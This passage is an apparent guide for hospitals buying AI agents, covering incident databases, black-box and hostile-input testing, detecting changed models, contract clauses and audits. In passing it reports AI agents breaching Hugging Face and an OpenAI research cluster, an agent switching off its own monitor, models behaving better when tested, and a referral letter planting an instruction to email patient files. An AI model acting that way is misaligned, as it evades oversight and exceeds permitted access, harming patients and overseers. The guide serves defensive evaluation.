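Several organisations collect AI incidents in public databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from the public and also relies largely on published reports. A hospital can search both databases for failures at other hospitals or for the name of a vendor it is considering.

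The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is a typical entry in its incident monitor. It contains a few AI-written sentences describing an attack by an autonomous agent, and a passage explaining why the event counts as an incident. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view. The entry is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. It accurately reflected what the public knew, but someone searching that day for incidents at OpenAI would have had no reason to open it.

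Because these databases depend on publicity, they are weakest on near misses. The message board in May and the alert on 27 June were the most useful warnings in the Hugging Face case, but no database could have listed them at the time. Reports that suppliers must make to a public authority may not become public either. Database entries also tend to describe the harm but omit the dates of detection and notice, so a customer has to find those in the original documents. The totals are even less reliable than suppliers' own counts, because a much-discussed event can produce dozens of articles and a little-noticed one none.

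Most of what goes wrong at customers is missing from incident databases. If the hospital's agent texts a patient the wrong dose, the supplier may never see the message, and the vendor may see it but not realise it was wrong. Staff therefore need a simple way to report such errors, and someone has to remove anything that could identify the patient, send the report to the vendor and ask it to inform the supplier. The hospital should save the prompt, the agent's actions and the model version as soon as it notices the error, before the vendor updates the system.

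## Testing the model yourself

By the time staff report an error, a patient may already have received the wrong message. The hospital can find some errors earlier, without the supplier's help, by testing the agent on invented patients. It should test the agent exactly as it will run on the ward, with the vendor's instructions and the same tools and permissions, because the model alone may behave quite differently.

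The hospital can measure the agent's error rate on everyday work by testing routine cases, such as moving an appointment. It should also test awkward cases, such as two patients with the same name, and hostile ones, such as a referral letter containing an instruction to email the patient's file to a stranger. Staff should decide in advance what counts as a failure, then check the message log and the records system rather than the agent's summary.

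These tests show only what goes in and what comes out. If the agent ignores the hostile letter, the hospital can't tell whether the protection came from the model, the supplier's filter or the vendor's software, so it doesn't know whose next update might remove that protection. The hospital also learns nothing about how the supplier uses the model internally. A model may also behave better in a test than on the ward if it detects that it is being tested.

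It is almost as hard for the hospital to find out whether its records were used for training. It could add a few invented patients with unusual details to its records, then ask later models about them from an account with no access to those records. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the records had reached a training set, but a wrong one would prove little, because models can't repeat most of what they were trained on.

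### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the agent passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million calls. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean tests. At two minutes per test, a nurse would need 1,000 hours to check them. These bounds hold only if the nurse notices every failure. If she notices only 80%, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean tests is nearly 0.4%.

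In real use, tests are often not independent, for example because the test cases resemble one another. If the 1,000 tests consist of 50 letters run 20 times each, and the agent nearly always treats a given letter the same way, the hospital has effectively run about 50 tests and the bound is 6%.

Failures on the ward also cluster. A new referral form that confuses the agent may cause the same error for every patient a clinic refers. At 1,000 messages a day, an average failure rate of 0.3% could mean three errors every day, or none for 99 days and 300 on the hundredth.

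Attackers look for the letter most likely to work and reuse it, so their success rate can be far higher than the model's average failure rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that a small test would miss. The researchers estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. A hospital may lack the expertise to do this, but it can take the letters that came closest to causing a failure, write variations on them and run each one many times.

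### How to detect a changed model

A customer can compare today's model with last month's to see whether it has changed, or with a copy from a trusted source to see whether it is the model they are paying for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats both comparisons as the same statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the models differ. The hospital or its vendor could proceed as follows.

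1. **Fix a test set.** Write about 200 clinical cases, plus a few short prompts with a limited choice of answers, such as "pick a number from 1 to 10". The short prompts help to show whether the model has changed, and the clinical cases show whether the change matters.
2. **Record a baseline.** Run every prompt many times when the hospital accepts the agent. Save the answers with the date, the model's exact name, the settings and the vendor's instructions.
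3. **Repeat the test on a schedule.** Use the same wording and settings each time. For the short prompts, a chi-squared test shows whether the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain. For the clinical cases, compare the error rates.
4. **Check any alarm.** Collect fresh answers, look at the supplier's public changelog and ask the vendor whether it has edited its instructions.
5. **Retest the agent if the change is real.** Run the full clinical and hostile tests again, since the old results may no longer apply.

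The number of runs matters because a few runs can miss an intermittent problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how users complained early, but the problem at first looked like normal variation. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

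If a bug on that scale raised the error rate of the affected requests from 5% to 25%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to about 8%. In 100 runs, that would mean 8 errors instead of 5, which could easily be luck. In 1,000 runs, it would mean 80 errors instead of 50, an increase that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### How well the tests work

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used short prompts to ask 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to pick from lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model favours different options, so its pattern of choices can identify it. The test sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with 5,000 stored ones from a trusted source. More than 99.5% of its decisions were correct for each of the four models that the researchers examined most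 closely. One test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

That accuracy figure barely reflects false alarms, because only one in 16 comparisons involved the right model. The researchers set the test to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. A hospital that ran it every week on an unchanged model would get two or three false alarms a year.

The vendor's instructions are a bigger problem, because the test often reported a difference when Miao and colleagues changed the instructions or settings but kept the same model. Minor changes triggered this result in up to 31% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and larger changes did so in every run with GPT-6 Sol. The hospital therefore can't compare its agent's answers with answers from the supplier's plain interface. It can compare the agent with its own baseline, or ask the vendor to run the test at the point where the vendor buys the model. Even then, the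 trusted source is normally the supplier's current service, which may differ from the version in the system card.

A compressed copy is much harder to detect than a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' method also did no better than chance when a compressed copy answered 20% of requests. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because its answer rarely shows whether it has been compressed, and an operator can instruct it to give another model's name.

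These were older models, and Miao and colleagues don't provide the missing evidence on newer ones, since they tested no compressed copies and only simulated a reseller that mixes two models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect compression, but the tester needs their own copy of the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide copies of the models behind their main products.

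Hardware could give firmer evidence, because some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and let the customer verify which model it is. Cai and colleagues found that running a small model this way reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. But customers can use this check only if the company running the model offers it.

### What monitoring has found

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model interfaces for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with each of several words. They found 37 probable changes, nearly all in models that anyone can download. They found none at OpenAI's 19 interfaces and two at the four run by Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These numbers are too small for a fair comparison, but a customer who buys through a cloud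 provider should test the model there rather than rely on the supplier's own record.

The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so some of the 37 detections may have been false alarms. The method also works only where the interface reveals the model's probabilities, as 23% of the interfaces surveyed did.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. The researchers search for short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which word it picks more often. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 interfaces. In one case, the hosting company's changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for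 one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year for each interface. However, the researchers chose inexpensive interfaces, and their method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, so it may not work on every frontier model.

The most worrying results come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 interfaces from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded established cloud services such as Azure, but a small vendor might use a cheap reseller, so the hospital should ask its vendor to name every company between it and the supplier.

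### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A customer can avoid some changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a model by a dated name such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. The supplier can point the undated name, gpt-5-mini, at a newer version. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the computers that run the model, or bugs, and it works only until the supplier retires the version. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the undated name will still work after that date and which model it will refer to.

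Notice periods for retiring models vary. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. An OpenAI email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, announced that a group of older models would close over the next three to six months. Resellers can set their own dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gave 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4, about six weeks before Anthropic's date of 15 June. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice but may adjust this for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

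The hospital would notice the disruption if a model stopped working, but it could miss an automatic upgrade, which keeps the agent running on a model that nobody there has tested. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Azure scheduled automatic upgrades for some GPT-4o customers from 9 March 2026, three weeks before the model's retirement. The hospital should ask its vendor to turn off automatic upgrades where possible.

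Suppliers send their notices to direct customers, so the hospital may hear nothing unless its contract requires the vendor to pass them on. Even a full 60 days is short for thorough testing, since the 1,000 hours of checking described above would occupy about three people full-time for the whole period. The hospital should also save the old model's answers before the model is retired. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement prevents researchers from making further comparisons, and a hospital investigating an error after the switch would have the same problem.

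### Permission to test

The hospital should read the vendor's, reseller's and supplier's terms before it sends hostile prompts. It should look for bans on bypassing safeguards or reverse engineering, limits on automated requests, and rules about publishing results. Software companies' bans on publishing results date back to at least the 1980s, when Oracle introduced one after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering measurements of its database.

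A supplier's filters might also flag a test as an attack and suspend the account, which could stop the live agent too. The hospital should therefore get written permission and use a separate account. It should also ask whether it may share the results with other hospitals.

Suppliers can restrict testing without changing their terms. In September 2025 OpenAI stopped allowing very short answers from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. This blocked the one-letter test there, though not on OpenAI's own interface. Cai and colleagues report that several suppliers removed or restricted a setting after researchers used it to work out a model's hidden probabilities. The suppliers may have wanted to protect trade secrets, but customers lost a way to check the model.

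### Sharing the work

If 30 hospitals each ran 1,000 tests on the same agent without a failure, they would have 30,000 tests together, and the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.01%. They would need to write different cases, because running the same 1,000 cases 30 times would add much less. A hospital association or joint purchasing group could collect the cases, run them and warn every member when the model changes. Hospitals that use different vendors can still share cases and checks on the underlying model, but each has to test its own agent.

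Checks for model changes are cheap enough that one hospital could run them for everyone, but clinical tests are expensive because experts have to write the cases and check the answers. Suppose a shared clinical testing programme costs $600,000 a year and is worth $50,000 to each of the 30 hospitals. Split equally, the cost would be $20,000 per hospital. But if the results are public, any hospital can read them without contributing, and if enough hospitals do this, the programme never starts.

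The association could include the cost in its membership fee, or ask members to contribute cases and staff time. It could limit the results to members, but then small clinics would miss warnings and the supplier would face less public pressure. A reasonable compromise is to publish serious failures immediately and reserve the detailed results for members. The association has to keep most of its test cases private anyway, because a supplier could train a model on published ones. Suppliers could pay for the programme instead, which would solve the free-rider problem but give them influence over tests of their own products.

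## Reading and negotiating the contract

The terms that limit the hospital's tests also determine what it can demand when a test fails. The hospital's contract is with its vendor. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* states that customers who reach Claude through another company's platform are subject to that company's terms. The supplier therefore makes its promises to the reseller or the vendor. The hospital should still read those promises, because they limit what the vendor can promise the hospital.

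OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms. The previous version took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes passages from the current version on indirect damages and on leaving after a cut in service, and these match the May 2025 wording. A customer should check the other clauses against the current text before signing. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contained no effective date in November 2026.

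Each company adds a data processing addendum, which covers how it handles personal data. OpenAI's took effect on 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's on 24 February 2025. The table combines these addenda with Anthropic's November terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' content | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | No |
| Warranty on the service | It will match its "Documentation" | None |
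| Notice of a personal data breach | "Without undue delay" | Within 48 hours of learning of it |
| Audit by the customer | Yearly, at the customer's expense, where data protection law requires it | Normally yearly, at the customer's expense |
| Notice of changes to the service | If an update materially reduces functionality | None in the main terms |
| Notice of changes to the terms | 30 days, if OpenAI judges them material | 30 days, except for changes in the law |
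| Limit on liability | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the limit | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, money the customer owes | Indemnities |

A hospital whose vendor uses Google's models can put the same eight questions to Google's terms.

### What the suppliers promise

Both companies say clearly whether they will train models on the hospital's records. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". OpenAI promises not to use a customer's content to "develop or improve" its services without the customer's agreement, which is broader than a promise about training. But both may use feedback freely, and if the hospital reports a wrong dose and attaches the conversation, it isn't clear whether the conversation counts as content or as feedback. The hospital can ask the vendor to get the supplier's interpretation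 in writing, but should remove patient details from such reports either way.

A hospital should first ask the vendor for proof that every company in the chain has signed terms covering patient records. OpenAI bars customers from submitting protected health information (patient data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA) unless they have signed its Healthcare Addendum, and even then it excludes some services. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lists "None" under special categories of personal data, a European legal term that includes health data.

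The warranties cover little. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and guarantees only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules. OpenAI also guarantees that the service will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as the documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available".

It is unclear whether a system card counts as Documentation. A customer could argue that it does because it is public and describes the model. OpenAI could reply that documentation normally means instructions for using the service, and that a card reports test results but does not guarantee that they will recur. Even if the customer won this argument, it might gain little, because an agent that leaked data as often as Astra did in OpenAI's workplace tests would still match the card.

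Neither company names its system cards or safety framework as part of the contract. Anthropic's terms incorporate its usage policy, list of supported regions, prices, data addendum and extra terms for particular services, and state that these documents are the parties' "entire understanding". OpenAI incorporates its service terms, usage policies and policy on sharing and publication. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, its index of such documents, lists neither system cards nor the Preparedness Framework. So when, in February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a customer on Anthropic's standard terms could not enforce that promise as a term of the contract, although a customer misled by a public safety claim might be able to sue for deception.

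#### Security and incidents

OpenAI's *Services Agreement Security Measures*, version 111124, covers matters such as staff logins, encryption, locked doors and a yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. It doesn't cover how the company trains its models or tests them for safety. If OpenAI materially weakens these measures, the customer may end the agreement, but only within five business days of the update. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update, so a customer who wants to keep this right has to check the document every week.

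OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require companies that sell to OpenAI to review their security programmes at least once a year, and sooner if an incident prompts it. OpenAI promises its own customers yearly audits, but not a review after an incident. A hospital that wants such a review can point out that OpenAI already asks its own suppliers for the same thing.

The promises to report incidents are narrow. OpenAI must report a breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys customers' personal data (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic uses a similar definition. If an agent inside OpenAI switches off its own monitor, as one did in October, OpenAI doesn't have to tell customers unless their personal data is affected. If the hospital's agent texts a patient the wrong dose, the supplier doesn't have to report it under these definitions, because nobody has breached the supplier's security.

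Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) previously required the company to notify a customer promptly if it knew or suspected that any of the customer's confidential information had leaked. The current confidentiality clause contains no such duty. If an intruder copied the vendor's instructions for the agent, or a plan of the hospital's network that contained no personal data, the standard terms would no longer require Anthropic to report it.

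Anthropic's 48-hour limit also starts when it learns of a breach, and the notice goes to its direct customer. If the supplier, the reseller and the vendor each take 48 hours to pass the news on, the hospital hears after six days, not counting the time the supplier took to discover the breach.

#### Changes to the model

OpenAI must warn customers about an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality", and customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave. A new model that writes better letters but leaks more records might not require a warning, since it arguably does more than the old one.

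Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its technical documentation, but this notice period doesn't appear in its commercial terms. Another copy of the documentation page, stored in August 2025, gives at least six months' notice, subject to a footnote. Anthropic also tells customers of cloud platforms to look up their own retirement dates and not rely on an email.

Under the commercial terms, Anthropic may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It may also suspend the service immediately if, for example, the service is under attack or a change in circumstances would materially raise the cost of providing it. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. The hospital therefore needs a way to send appointment changes and test results without the agent, whatever notice period its vendor agrees to.

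### What a customer may audit

The two addenda generally limit customers to auditing how a supplier handles their data, let the supplier provide a summary of someone else's audit instead, and give customers no right to audit training or safety testing. There are two exceptions.

OpenAI's addendum closely fits the first two parts. An audit must be "necessary to confirm" that OpenAI handles the customer's personal data as the addendum requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of its outside auditors' reports. The audit right exists only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws", so an American hospital should ask its lawyers whether it has the right.

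Anthropic's clause gives customers more. A customer may audit Anthropic's "applicable controls" and its compliance with the addendum, and Anthropic may not substitute a summary. But the two sides must first agree on the audit's scope, dates and length. The customer must also pay Anthropic's reasonable costs, unless the audit is required by law or follows a security breach. It may use the results only to satisfy its regulators or confirm compliance, so a hospital could not publish them to warn other hospitals.

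The second exception concerns training. Both addenda restrict what the supplier may do with personal data, so an auditor checking compliance could ask whether the customer's patient records had entered a training set. An audit is therefore one of the few ways to verify the answer to the hospital's first question. Such an audit would be difficult, because someone would have to trace the records through the supplier's data systems, and few hospitals could afford it. The auditor would also have no clear right under this mandate to ask what the scoring rewarded, whether the model cheated, or about the results of a dangerous-capability test.

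#### SOC 2

Most customers will read an outside auditor's report rather than commission their own audit. Anthropic offers its SOC 2 report on written request. OpenAI's security measures include a yearly SOC 2 Type II audit, and in its agreement the company offers customers a copy of its most recent audit reports once a year. Customers must keep the reports confidential.

SOC 2 is a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. Every report covers security, and the company can add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. To test this, the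 auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the company cancelled their access on time.

The hospital should begin with the description of the system, because the auditor's opinion covers only what is described there. OpenAI's agreement refers to audits of controls "for the Services", meaning the products it sells to businesses. An audit of those products could be entirely favourable without covering the research cluster that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. If the description includes the systems where the supplier stores its models, the report is useful evidence on who could copy or alter those models.

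The hospital should then check which dates the report covers, which failures the auditor found, and which outside companies, such as a cloud provider, the report leaves out. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing former employees from their accounts. If the vendor doesn't do this, a clean report on the supplier won't protect the hospital.

SOC 2 doesn't require a model to resist planted instructions, report its work accurately or stay within its permissions. Even its processing integrity category, which sounds related, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet objectives the company has set.

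#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work: who is responsible, how it assesses risks and effects on people, which controls it has chosen and why, and how it corrects problems. A certification body checks whether the organisation meets the standard and normally returns every year while the three-year certificate is valid.

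A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI risks and that an outsider has examined it. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate or specify which dangerous capabilities are acceptable. Two suppliers could both hold certificates even if one's model leaks records ten times as often as the other's. The hospital should ask for the certificate's scope statement, because a certificate might cover the sale of AI products but not research, or one subsidiary but not another. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

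A SOC 2 report gives the hospital better evidence about particular security controls, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it some evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for asking the safety questions. The hospital cannot learn from either document whether the results in a system card are correct.

### What a customer could recover

Suppose a customer pays a supplier $2 million a year and a failure costs the customer $50 million. Both companies limit their liability to twelve months' payments, so the customer recovers at most $2 million, or 4% of its loss.

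The customer could easily recover less. Both companies normally exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes lost data and the cost of buying a replacement service. If only $1 million of the loss is direct, the customer recovers 2%. If the failure happens three months into the contract, the customer has paid only $500,000 and recovers at most 1%.

The exceptions matter more than the size of the cap. OpenAI's agreement does not cap liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the current version. A customer could in principle recover the full $50 million by proving that OpenAI was grossly negligent, for example by showing that staff had ignored repeated warnings. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and the dispute would go to an arbitrator rather than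 a public court.

Anthropic's terms have no such exception, and their liability cap expressly applies to negligence. California law, which governs both companies' contracts for most customers outside Europe, does not let a company exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Any other claim under Anthropic's standard terms is probably subject to the cap unless an indemnity covers it.

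If OpenAI breaks its security promises, the customer may also claim indirect losses, but the total still can't exceed the cap. A hospital with $300,000 of direct losses and $5 million of lost income could recover up to the $2 million cap instead of only $300,000. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and under the same rule a customer that does so loses its own protection against claims for indirect losses. This is another reason to get written permission before testing the agent with hostile letters.

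#### Who pays when a patient sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Both suppliers indemnify customers mainly against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property rights. The cap doesn't apply to these indemnities, but they don't help a hospital whose agent has harmed a patient.

The customer's promise in return is much wider. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to any application it builds on OpenAI's models. If a patient sues OpenAI over a wrong dose that the vendor's agent sent, the vendor may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, without a cap. Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims related to the data they put into the model, except to the extent that a claim arises from causes such as Anthropic's own breach of the agreement.

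OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, similarly make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's own agentic features and for what those features do on their behalf. The terms also state that OpenAI's services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

Losses are even harder to recover when a customer buys through a vendor. Suppose a vendor serves 20 hospitals, each of which pays it $2 million a year, and the vendor pays its supplier $4 million in total. A faulty model update then costs each hospital $50 million, or $1 billion altogether. If the vendor's contracts have the same cap, the hospitals can claim $40 million between them, which is 4% of their losses. The vendor can claim at most $4 million of that from the supplier. It has to find the other $36 million itself, and a small vendor may go bankrupt before paying it. Even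 if a vendor agrees to a higher cap, the hospitals can recover only what its assets and insurance cover.

A hospital can ask for a higher liability cap for data breaches. A cap of five times the yearly fees would raise the maximum payout to $10 million, or 20% of the loss. For many hospitals, though, rights that don't depend on winning damages will be more useful: early warning, time to test a new model, and the option to leave with a refund.

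### Turning promises into clauses

Vendors often promise to inform customers "promptly" of "significant" problems, or to follow "industry-leading" safety practices. The hospital can't easily prove that a vendor has broken such promises. A better clause names an event that both sides can recognise, counts the deadline from a moment that leaves a record, and lists what the vendor must hand over. It should also require only what the vendor can do, which rules out most promises about the supplier's training data.

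The four drafts below are for the hospital's contract with its vendor. A lawyer should adapt them to local law.

The first replaces "the Vendor will promptly report significant safety incidents":

> The Vendor will notify the Hospital in writing within 72 hours of learning that (a) the Agent acted outside the permissions in Schedule A; (b) a filter or monitor listed in Schedule A was off for more than one hour while the Agent was in use; or (c) the Supplier or Reseller has reported an incident involving a model the Agent uses. The notice will state when the event began, who detected it and when, the model version, and any Hospital records affected. The Vendor will send a fuller report within 30 days.

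Part (c) covers published reports as well as private notices, so the vendor has to follow the supplier's announcements. Under this part, the hospital would have learned of OpenAI's July break-in within days of the first public account that named OpenAI, even though no patient data was involved. The hospital still wouldn't learn of an incident that the supplier keeps secret.

The second replaces "the Vendor may update the service from time to time":

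> The Agent will use only the model version and hosting company named in Schedule B. The Vendor will give 45 days' notice before changing the model version, the hosting company or the Agent's standing instructions, and will let the Hospital test the old and new versions side by side during that time. The Vendor will report any other change to the model, including compression, within two business days of learning of it. The Vendor may make an urgent security fix immediately if it notifies the Hospital within 24 hours. If the new version fails the tests in Schedule C, the Hospital may end the contract without charge and receive a refund of prepaid fees.

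The vendor can safely offer 45 days but not 90, because Anthropic, for example, gives its own customers 60. The clause treats compression differently because a reseller may compress a model without telling the vendor.

The third replaces "the Vendor tests its products rigorously":

> Before the Agent goes live, and before each change of model version, the Vendor will run the tests in Schedule C on the Agent as configured for the Hospital. It will deliver the results of every run, including failed and abandoned runs. For each test it will state the date, the model version, the safeguards in use, the number of trials and failures, and who ran and graded the test. It will keep the logs for two years and let the Hospital inspect them within ten business days of a request.

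The hospital should choose most of the tests in Schedule C itself and withhold some of the hostile letters from the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune the agent to pass. Requiring the vendor to report every run stops it from showing the hospital only the good ones.

The fourth replaces "the Vendor's AI partners undergo independent review":

> Once a year, within 30 days of a request, the Vendor will provide the latest independent report on its own security and on the Supplier's security and safety testing, in full, including the scope, the period covered and all exceptions. If the Vendor is not permitted to share a report, it will give the Hospital the assessor's name, the scope and the date, and will ask the Supplier in writing to let the Hospital read it in confidence. If no such report exists, the Vendor will say so in writing.

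A vendor can always comply with the last sentence. A written statement that no outsider has reviewed the supplier's safety testing is still useful to the hospital.

#### What a small customer can expect

A single clinic is unlikely to change a supplier's standard terms. It has more influence over a small vendor, and three of the four clauses mainly concern things the vendor controls. The model-change clause is probably the easiest to get, because the vendor has to plan for model retirements anyway. A vendor may accept the incident clause if it covers only the vendor's own agent and the supplier's public reports. The vendor may charge extra for the tests, but it can also sell the results to other hospitals.

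The clinic can expect to get one of the reports in the fourth clause, the SOC 2 report, under a confidentiality agreement, since the suppliers already offer theirs to direct customers. It is unlikely to get a private report on the supplier's safety testing, if one exists. The clinic should probably accept the fallback and use its bargaining power on model changes and test results.

A customer large enough to negotiate directly with OpenAI should put its clauses in a signed order form. Under the May 2025 agreement, the order form prevails over OpenAI's other terms, and changes to the general terms mostly don't affect an order form signed before OpenAI announces the changes. An order placed through an automated web page doesn't have this protection. But OpenAI's November service terms also contain a clause giving them priority over the customer's agreement, so a negotiated clause should state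 that it prevails over them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also take priority over its commercial terms.

### What large buyers have obtained

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers and which gave them control of logs. This is a real concession to customers with confidential work, such as banks and hospitals, and it shows that suppliers will change their arrangements when enough large customers share a problem. But control of logs doesn't help answer the hospital's questions about training, testing or the supplier's own agents.

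Large businesses may have negotiated better terms in private, but public contracts are easier to examine. The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for public agencies, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell through it on modified terms. In one version of its agreement for these buyers, OpenAI adds a partial refund if it discontinues a service that the agency has paid for. In an older version, OpenAI agreed that material changes to its policies would not apply unless the agency accepted them. A hospital could reasonably ask for both terms. These terms protect the buyer's money and the stability of its contract, but they don't give it more information about safety.

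Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, government customers get "only those rights as are granted to all other Customers", apart from limited exceptions that the law requires. Government customers that want more rights therefore have to ask for them.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires US federal agencies buying large language models to request an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card. The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so its main purpose is to let agencies judge whether a model is truthful and neutral. The order discourages agencies from demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data.

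A system card may be worth more to a customer if the supplier hands it over under a contract than if the supplier only posts it on a website. The supplier would find it harder to deny that the card is documentation "provided" to the customer, so a buyer of OpenAI's services would have a better argument that the warranty covers it. The buyer could strengthen that argument by listing the card and its date in a schedule to the contract and adding a sentence in which the supplier confirms that the results are accurate and complete. A hospital outside the federal government can copy this approach at little cost.

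The best-known contract dispute of 2026 was over what the customer could do with the supplier's models, not what the supplier had to reveal about them. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic sued. If the department had won every point, its contract would have permitted more uses without giving it any more information about how Anthropic trained, tested or monitored the models.

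## Judging outside evaluations, ratings and certificates

The fourth draft clause asks the vendor for an independent report on the supplier's safety testing. The vendor could reply with any of four quite different documents, because the outsider may have tested one model, reviewed a report that the supplier wrote, rated the supplier from public documents, or audited the supplier with access to non-public information.

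The most common outside evaluation is a test of one model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test how well it could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack. Results like these help answer the hospital's question about behaviour, but they become outdated when the model does, and the testers usually learn little about how the supplier trained the model or monitors it.

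A reviewer of a supplier's report checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) wrote in its original review of that argument, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," and later published an updated version of the review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A vendor could truthfully tell the hospital that METR agreed the risk was low without mentioning the threshold, so the hospital should read METR's own summary.

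A rating covers many suppliers at once, but the people who compile it see little more than the hospital could find for itself. An audit can cover systems that the hospital can't test, such as the AI agents that suppliers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from such agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Four levels of assurance

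Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level shows how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the supplier is. Auditors working at AAL-2 could well conclude that a supplier is careless.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
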